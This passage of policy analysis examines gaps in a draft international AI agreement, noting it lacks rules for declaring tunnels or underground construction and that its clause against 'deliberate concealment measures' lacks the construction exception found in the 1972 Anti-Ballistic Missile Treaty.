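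The draft requires states to declare their chips and the facilities that house them, but has no equivalent rule for tunnels. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes design checks only for declared data centers. Neither would require a state to explain a new mine or metro depot before it contained any chips.

One clause in the draft might still apply to a cover project, because it forbids "deliberate concealment measures" that stop other states from using their satellites and other sensors to verify compliance. The wording resembles the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which exempted existing construction practices. The AI draft has no such exception, so a state might accuse another of concealment merely for building underground. The accused state could reply that it wanted protection from drones, and the draft does not settle which state would be right.
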